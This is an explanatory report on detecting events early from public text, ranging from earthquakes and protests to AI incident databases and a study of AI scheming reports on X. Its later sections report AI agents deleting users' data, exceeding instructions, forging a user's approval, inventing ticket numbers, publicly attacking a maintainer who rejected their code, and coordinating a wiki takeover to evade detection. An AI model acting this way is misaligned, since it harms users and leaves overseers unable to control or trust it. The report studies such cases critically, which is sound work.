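The harmonic mean doesn't require the signals to be independent, but small values dominate it. If one of four equally weighted signals has a *p* of 0.01 and the other three have 0.5, which is no evidence of growth, the combined value is 4/(100 + 2 + 2 + 2), or 0.038. That is low enough to trigger the alarm. Kogan and colleagues expected the combination to reduce the influence of news coverage on searches and posts, but a strong enough burst of news-driven posts could trigger the alarm alone.

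The combined signal started to rise a median of 19.5 days before confirmed cases and 29 days before deaths. It caught about 75% of the upward trends, while only one of the individual signals caught more than 60%. The scoring was generous, since a signal counted as correct if the official figure began to rise at any time in the next 30 days. Tests were also scarce in spring 2020, which delayed the official figures and accounted for part of the lead. In a stricter trial, Kogan and colleagues fitted the method to data from March to May and applied it to data from June to September. It predicted half of the upward trends in cases two weeks ahead and three-quarters one week ahead.

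*Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* (Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues, 2023) tested similar methods on 367 outbreaks in 97 US counties. The study dated each outbreak from the week when infected people began to infect more than one other person each, on average, and counted a warning as early if it came up to six weeks before. It also tested a rule that any official could apply without digital traces, which was to raise an alarm whenever confirmed cases were higher than the week before.

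| Reason for the alarm | Early warnings (of 367 outbreaks) | False alarms | Early warnings as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases rose since last week | 337 (92%) | 617 | 35% |
| More searches for "How long does covid last?" | 237 (65%) | 374 | 39% |
| Several digital sources combined | 254 (69%) | 110 | 70% |

The case counts gave early warning of more outbreaks than the digital traces did, but the combined traces greatly improved precision. The false alarms in the table exclude alarms that preceded a milder rise in cases. The combined method had 36 of these, and counting them as false lowers its precision from 70% to about 64%.

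### Civil unrest

EMBERS, a system that forecast protests in ten Latin American countries, was tested unusually reliably because outsiders scored its warnings as they arrived. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the system. From November 2012, EMBERS processed tweets, Facebook pages, news, blogs and economic data and e-mailed about 40 warnings a day. Each warning gave the date and city of the expected protest, the section of the population involved, the reason, whether it would be violent, and a probability (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014, *‘Beating the news’ with EMBERS*). Each month, analysts at MITRE, a separate organisation, used newspapers to compile a record of actual protests to score the warnings against.

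Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe in detail one month in which recall was 82%, precision was 69% and the average lead time was 8.9 days. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports that by the third year recall was 79%, precision was 87% and the lead time was 9.8 days.

Those numbers should be discounted somewhat. Lead time was measured to the newspaper report, so a warning sent on the day of a protest could still count as a day early. Under the looser of two scoring rules, a warning could be matched with any protest in the same country within seven days of the predicted date. The ten countries had hundreds of protests a month, so many warnings would have matched one by chance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore compared EMBERS with a model that only projected the rate of protests in the previous three months. EMBERS did better, particularly in naming the place.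 On a four-point scale for the accuracy of date, place, type and participants, it scored about 0.4 points higher under the looser rule and 1.0 higher when the predicted and actual places had to be within 300 kilometres of each other.

Much of that skill came from reading announcements. One of the system's five models looked for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date, and it ignored tweets that fewer than 20 people had reposted. Unions and parties have to publicise a march, sometimes weeks ahead, if they want thousands of people to come. Muthiah and colleagues write that the lead time was, surprisingly, the easiest of IARPA's targets to meet.

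Spontaneous protests were harder to forecast. In June 2013, a rise in bus fares set off the largest demonstrations in Brazil's recent history. EMBERS missed their start but tracked their later growth and spread, and about 68% of its alerts in that period came from the model for planned protests. Muthiah and colleagues treat such protests as a separate class because the grievance is known but nobody can tell which incident will set them off.

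Other misses occurred because EMBERS had trouble recognising dates. In early 2015, the developers replaced its date-recognition software and adapted the new software to Portuguese by translating its Spanish rules. The translation worked poorly, and EMBERS failed to foresee how large Brazil's protests of March 2015 would become. In Mexico, protesters referred to December 1, 2014, with the hashtag #1Dmx, which EMBERS couldn't read as a date. It had forecast a nationwide protest for that day, but missed its size and the cities involved.

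Muthiah and colleagues also ran EMBERS with only part of its data. Without social media, recall fell by 33%, but the average lead time grew by 30%. With only social media, recall fell by 14% and the average lead time by 55%. Social media thus helped EMBERS find more protests, while news and blogs helped it find them earlier.

A correct warning of a protest can also be counted as a false alarm. If the government settles the grievance in time, the organisers may cancel the march, and MITRE's analysts would have no event to match to the forecast. The same would happen to a warning about an AI system if the company fixed the fault before it harmed anyone.

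### Drug side effects

Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to regulators, and the WHO's database VigiBase collects these reports from around the world. The European WEB-RADR project tested whether social media posts would reveal side effects sooner than these reports. *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) used millions of Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015 that mentioned any of 75 drugs. Its ground truth was 200 validated safety signals and, separately, 62 drug-label changes by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

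Raw counts would mostly identify popular drugs and common complaints. Caster and colleagues therefore also used measures of disproportion, such as the *proportional reporting ratio*:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Here *a* is the number of posts that mention both the drug and the symptom, *b* is the number that mention the drug without the symptom, and *c* and *d* are the same two counts for all other drugs. If 20 of 1,000 posts about a drug mention dizziness, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 posts about other drugs, the ratio is 2% divided by 1%, or 2. A high ratio suggests a side effect but doesn't prove it, because people may have been dizzy before they took the drug.

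They scored each method by the area under its *receiver operating characteristic curve*, which is the probability that a genuine side effect gets a higher score than a drug–symptom pair with no known link. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Every method scored between 0.47 and 0.53 on Twitter and Facebook. The same methods scored between 0.55 and 0.69 on VigiBase, which is mediocre but clearly better than chance.

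| Known before the reference date | Twitter and Facebook, at best | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| 200 validated safety signals | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| 62 changes to US drug labels | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

Caster and colleagues concluded that broad statistical searches of social media perform poorly and should not be done at the expense of other safety work. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2024 review of 60 studies, objects that the project, WEB-RADR, recognised side effects mainly by matching strings of text, a very basic technique even then. A search for "dizziness" would miss a patient who writes that the room won't stop spinning. The objection is fair, so WEB-RADR is better evidence against its method than against the usefulness of the posts. The review also mentions narrower uses where posts could help, such as studying the effects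 of drugs taken during pregnancy, about which regulators receive few reports.

Reading posts more accurately would not change who writes them, though. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared reviews on the website AskaPatient with reports to the FDA. For the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, only 2.5% of the muscle pain on the website was serious, compared with 38.2% in the official reports. The reviewers were also about ten years younger. A regulator who relied on such a site would learn much less about the harm that leads to a drug's withdrawal than about discomfort.

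### Why the results differ

Earthquakes are well suited to detection from public text. Many people feel them at the same time, independently of one another, and describe them in a few distinctive words. Analysts know how often people use those words on an ordinary day, and they can check an alarm against instruments within minutes. The other fields have fewer of these advantages.

| Condition | Earthquakes | COVID-19 in early 2020 | Protests | Drug side effects |
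|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent witnesses | Yes, in populated areas | Few at first, then many who followed the same news | Few organisers, many participants | Many patients, but few posts about serious harm |
| Short, distinctive vocabulary | Yes | No, "fever" fits many illnesses | Partly, in calls to strike or march | No, patients describe common symptoms in everyday language |
| Felt at once | Yes | No, symptoms take days | Often announced in advance | Often not, and patients may suspect another cause |
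| Known background rate | Yes, from the previous hour | No, the disease was new | Yes, from previous months | Only roughly |
| Quick confirmation | Minutes | Days or weeks | About a month | Often years |

Comparing cases within a field is more informative than comparing the four fields, which can't show which of the five conditions matters most, especially since earthquakes meet all of them and side effects meet almost none. The Samoa earthquake was violent and sudden, but the detector had no witnesses there. In the California drill, many participants used exactly the right word, but there was no earthquake. In Mexico, the protesters and the date were public, but the software missed the date because of an unfamiliar spelling. In each case, losing one condition was enough to spoil the result, even though most of the others still held.

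The five conditions apply mainly to systems that infer an event from the number of posts. Two of the successes did not depend on many people posting. ProMED's warning began with one post about one notice, and EMBERS got most of its lead time from organisers who announced their own plans. In both cases the original author had direct knowledge, as a health agency has of its patients or a union has of its own march. One text by such an author can replace hundreds of witnesses, provided that a reader recognises its importance, as Pollack did and HealthMap's software did not. Jason Lemkin's post about his deleted database was such a text.

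Quick confirmation lets operators find out which alarms were false and adjust the system, though unlike the other factors, it can't make the first alarm any faster. Earle and colleagues could check every trigger against a seismic catalogue, and MITRE's monthly scores showed the developers of EMBERS how well their system was performing. A drug-safety analyst may wait years to learn whether a suspected side effect is real, and a bad method can stay in use all that time.

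Language models mainly reduce the need for distinctive vocabulary. A model can recognise that a spinning room means dizziness or that #1Dmx is a date, so it should identify what people describe better than WEB-RADR's string matching does. It can't supply reports from witnesses who never posted, or the missing figures on exposure. Replacing keywords with a language model should therefore help most where many people describe the same problem in different words.

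### Predictions for AI incidents and capability jumps

The same conditions suggest different prospects for early warning of four kinds of AI event. A chatbot that suddenly starts giving strange answers resembles an earthquake, because many users notice on the same day and anyone can repeat the prompt. An agent's misbehaviour often has a single witness, whose post provides strong evidence if it includes a log but very little otherwise. People who misuse AI in secret try to leave nothing recognisable, and their victims may never learn that AI was involved. For capability jumps, the trend in test scores provides a background rate, but hardly anyone outside the company has used the model before its release. After the release, people who try it have usually read what others think of it, so their enthusiasm spreads more like news of a Nintendo game than news of an earthquake.

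The table turns these expectations into predictions, each with a result that would count against it.

| | Chatbot failures | Agent misbehaviour | Covert misuse | Capability jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent witnesses | Yes, if the fault reaches many users | Often one user, or none | Scattered victims | Many after release, but they influence each other |
| Short, distinctive vocabulary | Rarely | Rarely, though logs can help | No | No, most releases attract praise |
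| Noticed at once | Strange answers yes, subtle errors no | Deleted data yes, hidden actions no | Rarely | Within days of release |
| Known background rate | No, usage data are mostly private | No | No | Yes, if test scores follow a trend |
| Quick confirmation | Often, by repeating the prompt | Only with access to logs | No, it takes an investigation | Yes, by running tests after release |
| Prediction | Posts come before the company's statement when a fault is sudden and visible | Single detailed posts reveal cases, but the number of posts doesn't follow the rate of failures | Public text is rarely the first source | Posts identify a jump soon after release, but rarely before |
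| Evidence against it | Companies usually announce such faults first | Post counts rise and fall with an independent count of failures | Outsiders regularly expose misuse from public text before companies or governments do | Dated posts repeatedly foresee jumps, with few false predictions |

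## What do AI incident databases record, and how late?

Testing those predictions requires an independent record of what went wrong and when. For AI, the closest substitutes are two public catalogues, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both rely mainly on news articles, so they usually record an event only after the news has reported it. A user's post that precedes the news will therefore nearly always precede the catalogue entry too.

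### From article to entry

Anyone can submit an article to the AIID about an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Human editors then decide whether the article describes a new incident, belongs with an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the database held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026 and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. They also report that most of the contributors who corresponded with the AIID submitted incidents they happened to read about.

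The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how software compiles the monitor's entries. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those covering the same story into "events". About 1,000 events a day carry AI-related tags. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received. Another model uses three articles from prominent outlets to write the title, the summary and details such as country and severity. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

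The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger because it is automated. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries in it, made up of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD listed about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026, and the monitor's front page showed about 19,660 in early December. Between those dates it gained more than 30 entries a day, as many as the AIID adds in nearly three weeks.

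Many of the monitor's entries describe warnings or fears about AI rather than events that went wrong. The 20 newest in early December included warnings from Bill Gates, the head of MI6 and the investor Jaan Tallinn, all classified as hazards. Six of the 20 concerned fears that AI could break encryption. Two of these described the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, and one reported that browser makers were dropping an encryption standard after a warning from the US National Security Agency. The monitor can therefore record a rise in AI capability, but in this case it did so only after an official warning.

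Most harm never reaches either catalogue. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and disclose it, and then the report has to reach the database and fall within its scope. If each of the six filters let through half the cases that reached it, only one in 64 would become an entry. Some kinds of harm pass far more easily than others. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user may spread online and draw a statement from the company. A credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English may penalise residents of certain postcodes for years without anyone reporting the pattern.

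The databases are more useful for confirming a warning than for refuting one. A post that matches an entry probably describes a real event, but an unmatched post may be a false alarm or may describe an event that no newspaper covered. Researchers who treat every unmatched post as false will underestimate the precision of public discourse. They will also misjudge its recall if they count only the events that newspapers reported.

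### A test against California's collision reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case where a news-based database can be checked against a mandatory record. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026) compared the monthly number of self-driving incidents in the AIID with the number of collisions reported to the state. They list the period as January 2019 to February 2025 and count 85 months, but those dates span only 74.

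The two series were only weakly correlated (0.123). Because newspapers may take time to report a collision, Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the AIID two months behind, and no shift produced a statistically significant correlation. A constant delay therefore doesn't explain the mismatch.

They also sorted every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", based on how high the count was and whether it was rising. The phases from the two sources agreed in 15.3% of months. Since random labels would sometimes agree too, they calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

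κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two sources agreed in 13 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. Much of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California had at least one collision in every month.

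A third test looked for *changepoints*, dates when the typical level of a series shifts. The state's data had five and the AIID's had three. Only two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024.

News coverage can raise the number of recorded incidents even as collisions fall. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, and Cruise suspended its service. Its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AIID didn't show this drop. The average number of self-driving incidents it recorded was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to the burst of news coverage.

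The test makes the database look somewhat worse than it is. The AIID had at most four self-driving incidents a month, some of them outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. Counts as small as the AIID's vary a lot by chance. Over the full series from 2014, the monthly count had a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75. For rare, independent events, chance alone produces a variance about equal to the mean, which leaves only about 0.13 for real changes in the rate. Even if the AIID had recorded a constant share of all collisions, chosen at random, its correlation with the state's figures would have been only about √(0.13/0.75), or 0.4. The actual correlation was much lower, but no statistical method could have extracted a precise trend from so few incidents.

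Abraham and colleagues reply that an expert who reads the entries can recover what the statistics miss. They excluded incidents involving Teslas and the few incidents outside California, then assumed that no company would knowingly make its cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents would mainly follow miles driven. From the remaining articles, they identified three turning points: the first incident involving a Google (now Waymo) car in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in California by June 2022, and its exit after the accident of October 2023. The last two are within about six months of changepoints in the state's data, in December 2021 and August 2023.

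The result is promising, but the test wasn't blind, because Abraham and colleagues both read the entries and analysed the state's figures for the same paper. A better test would give the entries to several experts who had never seen those figures and compare the dates they chose. Abraham and colleagues also identified changes in how widely companies used the cars, but they acknowledge that this didn't show whether each car had become more or less dangerous.

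### How late the reports are

Abraham and colleagues also measured the delay between an incident and the reports about it. For self-driving cars, the mean was 170 days. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people) after 2021, the median was one day and the mean was 17. Comparing the two means is fairer than comparing the self-driving mean with the deepfake median, because a few articles that appear years late can greatly raise a mean while barely affecting the median. Abraham and colleagues fitted a curve to the self-driving delays, and its median is about 17 days.

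Deepfakes probably reach the news sooner because they have to circulate to have any effect, whereas a minor crash may become news only when somebody sues or a regulator investigates. Some recorded delays are shorter than the real ones. One AIID entry covers at least 19 occasions on which Waymo cars reportedly passed stopped school buses, but it has a single date, December 4, 2025, so an article published that day would appear to have no delay.

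Incidents reach readers of the database later still, because an editor must first create an entry. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 entries that the AIID added from May to July 2026, which brought its numbering to 1618. Of the first 122 entries, 119 are dated, and only 41 of those concern events from those three months. One of the older cases is a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, after police allegedly relied on facial recognition. Editors added many of the older cases when they went back through past coverage, so a late entry doesn't always mean that the public learned of the event late.

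Since reports keep arriving, the most recent months always look too quiet. Public health agencies face the same problem with late case reports, and Abraham and colleagues borrow their remedy. They divide the count so far by the share of reports that should have arrived by now, judging by past delays:

estimated total = count so far / *F*(*t*)

Here *F*(*t*) is the share of delays that last no longer than *t* days. The self-driving delays fit a *lognormal* distribution best, which means that their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. The logarithms have a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59, so

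*F*(*t*) = Φ((ln *t* − 2.84) / 2.59),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. After 30 days, ln *t* is 3.40, *z* is 0.22 and *F* is 0.59. Suppose that six incidents from a particular day are on record 30 days later. The estimated total is then 6/0.59, or about ten. The table repeats the calculation for other waiting times.

| Days since the incidents | Share of reports expected by then | Estimated total if six are on record |
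|---|---|---|
| 7 | 36% | 16 |
| 30 | 59% | 10 |
| 90 | 74% | 8 |
| 180 | 82% | 7 |
| 365 | 88% | 7 |

An analyst covering a whole month has to make this calculation separately for early and late days, because reports about the last week have had less time to arrive.

The correction is least reliable when an early warning would need it most. After a week, it nearly triples the count and magnifies chance variation by the same factor. Even after 30 days, an estimate of ten incidents based on six reports has a standard error of about four. Abraham and colleagues limited the correction for deepfakes to a factor of five because a month with very few reports could otherwise produce an absurd total.

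The estimates also depend on reports that take years to appear. According to the fitted curve, 82% of self-driving reports arrive within 180 days. But Abraham and colleagues corrected only the latest six months because about 95% of the reports in their data arrived within that time. The two figures imply quite different totals for a month that ended half a year ago. If a sudden rise in public interest leads journalists to report crashes in two days instead of two weeks, the formula will overestimate how many reports are still to come. And since *F* covers only incidents that are eventually reported, the correction can't add the ones that never are.

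### Harm, exposure and attention

Even a complete and prompt count of incidents would depend on both how dangerous AI systems are and how much they are used. For self-driving cars, mileage reports help separate the two. From December 2020 to November 2024, the AIID recorded 39 incidents while companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count stayed almost flat while the rate per mile declined, so the count alone would not have shown the decline. This is weak evidence that the cars became safer, because the decline could be due to chance (*p* = 0.274) and some of the incidents happened outside California.

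Hardly any other AI system has a mileage record, so Mengesha and colleagues suggest using whatever sources exist to estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, then comparing how fast each has grown. They call a trend *escalating* if exposure and harm per use both rise, and *mitigating* if exposure rises while harm per use falls. If exposure falls, the trend is *concentrating* when harm per use rises and *receding* when it falls. They recommend drawing no conclusion if plausible estimates of either harm or exposure differ by more than a factor of 100.

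Mengesha and colleagues tried this on conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a response as harmful if it encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, whether or not the user was later hurt. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that later models gave far fewer undesirable responses in difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues applied these findings to all chatbots. They estimated that weekly US users rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, while the share of bad responses fell from about 60% to 8%.

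| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | × 10 |
| Separate individual cases among the OECD's entries | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Share of those conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

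The problem appears to have grown tenfold or shrunk by almost half, depending on the row of the table. Most of the growth in the OECD's entries came from duplicates, lawsuits over known cases and general articles about the danger. In the AIID, two general entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about its users, raised the estimated number of harmful conversations from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025.

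Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating, with "medium" confidence. After allowing for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in exposure, they give a 58.6% probability that the trend is mitigating, 9.8% that it is escalating, and 31.6% that the data are inconclusive. Even these probabilities may be too confident. The 60% and 8% figures come from conversations that OpenAI had chosen as challenging, so they probably overstate how often chatbots respond badly in ordinary ones. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots, including companion apps popular with teenagers, improved as much as ChatGPT did. The estimate depends on figures that came from OpenAI itself, so public discussion could not have replaced them.

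Media attention also distorts the counts. The OECD notes on its front page that incidents seem to be attracting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. If newspapers publish twice as many stories about AI but only 50% more about AI incidents, the incident share falls by a quarter even though the count rises. A falling share doesn't prove that AI is safer, because it also falls when newspapers write more about AI companies' stock prices. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and compares how much of the coverage each receives. This is a sound way to study what journalists find important, and the report presents its results as trends in coverage.

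The AIID's editors influence its counts in a similar way. At least 15 of the entries added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, because Atherton became interested in fake videos around the country's election and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, but *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the drop to a limitation in data collection, not to a real decline in incidents.

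Abraham and colleagues tried to remove both distortions from the AIID's 296 deepfake incidents. They estimated exposure from the number of "stars" (public bookmarks) that eight deepfake programs had received on the code-sharing site GitHub, and attention from Google searches for "deepfake". The adjusted series shifted upwards in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged.

Nobody could have had this apparent year of early warning at the time, because the calculation used data up to September 2025. In that respect it resembles the corrected curve that Google published after its flu model missed the first wave of H1N1. The date is also uncertain, since the study's own checks place the main shift in September 2021 or February 2022 under other settings. GitHub stars show how many programmers liked a tool, which may have little to do with how many fraudsters use it. From February to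 September 2025, the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period the study identified, yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-term average because the number of stars had also multiplied. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal. Their three forecasting models, using the same incidents, predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 a month for the following year.

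### Duplicates, wrong dates and circular entries

The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Important stories usually run longer, and the monitor's methodology page warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. The takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents has at least three entries in the monitor. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates it to spring 2024, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* says it began in May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* combines it with the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page lists a single incident, number 1668, with three reports and the date May 24, 2026.

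The wrong years may have come from the language model that writes the summaries, since news articles often give a month without a year. These errors would make a study of lead times unreliable. Anyone who relied on the entry dated May 2023 would conclude that the agents had operated for more than three years before the public found out, when the actual delay was only months. Researchers can avoid this by using the monitor only to find the original posts, logs and articles, and taking dates from those.

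Some entries record a study of incidents as if it were an incident. The OECD's entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, for example, is about a study of nearly 700 cases of AI misbehaviour. Anyone counting entries would count those cases as one new event in March 2026, although they had happened over several months, and would count twice any that already had their own entries. The 15 articles listed under the entry all report on the same study, yet the software labelled 14 of them as describing an incident and one as describing a hazard. One of the 15 is from Democratic Underground, a political discussion forum, although the OECD describes its sources as reputable international news outlets.

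Human editors can start a similar loop. On February 2, 2026, Atherton published a roundup of the AIID's 108 newest entries with the heading "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". The claim was based on what contributors and editors had added over three months, and there was no estimate of how common such fraud was. Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the *Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". In May, Atherton mentioned that the newspaper had taken up the analysis. If the OECD's software had logged the *Guardian* article as a new incident, one editor's impression of the news would have looked like independent evidence that fraud was increasing.

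## Can users' posts reveal AI misbehaviour?

A database built from news articles can't include a failure that only one user saw and no journalist covered, so in 2026 several groups of researchers turned to what users write. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched X for signs of *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users didn't intend. They chose X partly because Jason Lemkin's report about Replit had appeared there first. Their paper, *Scheming in the wild*, reports 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 12, 2025, and March 12, 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the work.

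### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for transcripts, because a conversation is better evidence than a user's description of it. They collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word for misbehaviour (such as "sabotage") or an expression of alarm (such as "yikes"), and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The search used more than 1,000 keywords.

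A cheap language model, told to keep borderline posts, then discarded those clearly unrelated to scheming. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and the text in their images and scored each post from 0 to 9. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and grouped those about the same event.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected from X | 3,391,950 | |
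| Posts kept by the first model | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

Under the scoring rule, irrelevant posts and ordinary errors get 0 or 1, and a claim without evidence gets 2. Posts get 3 or 4 if they include some evidence but an ordinary mistake could still explain it. A 5 requires clear evidence in a transcript or screenshot, and a scheming-related explanation must be more plausible than a mundane one, but the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. A post scored 7 should concern a sceptical expert, and 8 and 9 are for severe behaviour that is clearly strategic. The model was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt.

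The scale combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so a well-documented minor incident and a poorly documented disaster can both get a 5. This makes the score a poor measure of severity, but it is acceptable if used only to decide which posts people read first, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend.

### How accurate were the scores?

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by the same rule. Shaffer Shane and colleagues then compared the ratings using *quadratic weighted kappa*, a version of Cohen's kappa for scores on a scale:

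κ = 1 − Σ*w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ*w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ, with *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)²

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of posts to which one rater gave *i* points and the other *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Because the formula squares each difference, a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. The two experts' agreement was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of nine models, reached 0.77 against the experts' consensus. It was also the most consistent across three scorings of the same posts.

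This doesn't show that the model was better than an expert. The consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores, and averaging cancels out some of each expert's quirks, so it is easier to match than a single expert's scores. The researchers also chose the best model using the same 52 posts, which tends to overstate its performance.

Kappa also hardly penalises confusing a 4 with a 5, because the scores are only one point apart. That mistake matters most here, since only posts scoring 5 or more count towards the total. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. A slightly stricter scorer could have reduced the total from 698 to 182.

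The test set was also very different from the posts on X. The researchers chose its 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas only one in 205 posts that reached the second model scored 5 or more. When so few posts qualify, even a tiny error rate can produce a large share of false alarms. If the model wrongly passed one unsuitable post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 accepted posts would be false alarms. If it wrongly passed one in 400, about half would be. Even at that higher rate, and even if all 52 test posts had been unsuitable, the researchers would have had only a 12% chance of seeing any such mistake in the test. They could have estimated the precision to within about seven percentage points by having people read a random 200 of the 895 accepted posts instead.

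To guard against fakes, the model was instructed to reject advertisements, scams, memes, jokes and conversations in which the user had deliberately provoked the behaviour, and to judge whether the evidence was plausible. Links to shared conversations are hard to forge because the AI company hosts them, but screenshots are easy to edit, and a model can judge only whether they look plausible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues investigated the background of some incidents and suggest contacting the original posters when more certainty is needed.

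Counting events instead of posts caused problems too. Software first grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. This worked well for famous cases. For instance, it counted 112 posts about an agent that deleted a user's emails as one incident.

But a later review counted five posts about Replit as five separate incidents. An October 2025 post describes a deletion that matches Lemkin's case from July, and a December post reports the deletion again. Two others are a report that Replit's agent had wiped a codebase and a follow-up. The fifth is a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The five posts therefore included only two separate Replit events, one of which happened before the study period began.

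The study calls this review manual, although an appendix lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool used. Five posts hardly change a total of 698, but the review covered only groups of at least three posts, so it couldn't find repeated stories that the software hadn't grouped together.

### What the agents did

The incident that scored 8 happened in February 2026. An AI agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that named Shambaugh and accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Shambaugh described the episode on his blog, and the agent's owner later published the agent's standing instructions. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, nothing in those instructions was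 explicitly designed to cause such an attack.

This case is unusually easy to check, because the proposal, the rejection and the attack were all public and the victim recognised what had happened. But there is no obvious official report to measure a lead time against.

Most of the other incidents were smaller. Agents deleted files, changed settings or published software against instructions, and some misreported their work. One coding agent wrote an approval for putting a website online and attributed it to the user. For months, xAI's chatbot Grok told a user about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist. Among the more harmful cases, one agent deleted a system containing two and a half years of students' work, and another erased a user's whole drive, including years of photographs. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund gave about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had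 asked for far less.

An opinion piece on the Indian site Sify objects to the study's vocabulary and insists that "no AI is scheming, cheating or lying". Shaffer Shane and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that misunderstood instructions could explain many of the worst losses and that scheming is difficult to establish in any single incident. In some reports, the evidence of a motive is the model's own explanation, such as that it had faked a repair "so you'd stop being angry". But a model that an angry user accuses of lying may confess because a confession fits the conversation. The researchers also warn that even the reasoning a model writes before it answers doesn't always reflect how it reached the answer.

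The dispute about motives matters less for early warning, because the owner of the erased drive lost the photographs whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or disobeyed them. The study is good evidence that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and misreport what they have done, but much weaker evidence that they conceal goals of their own.

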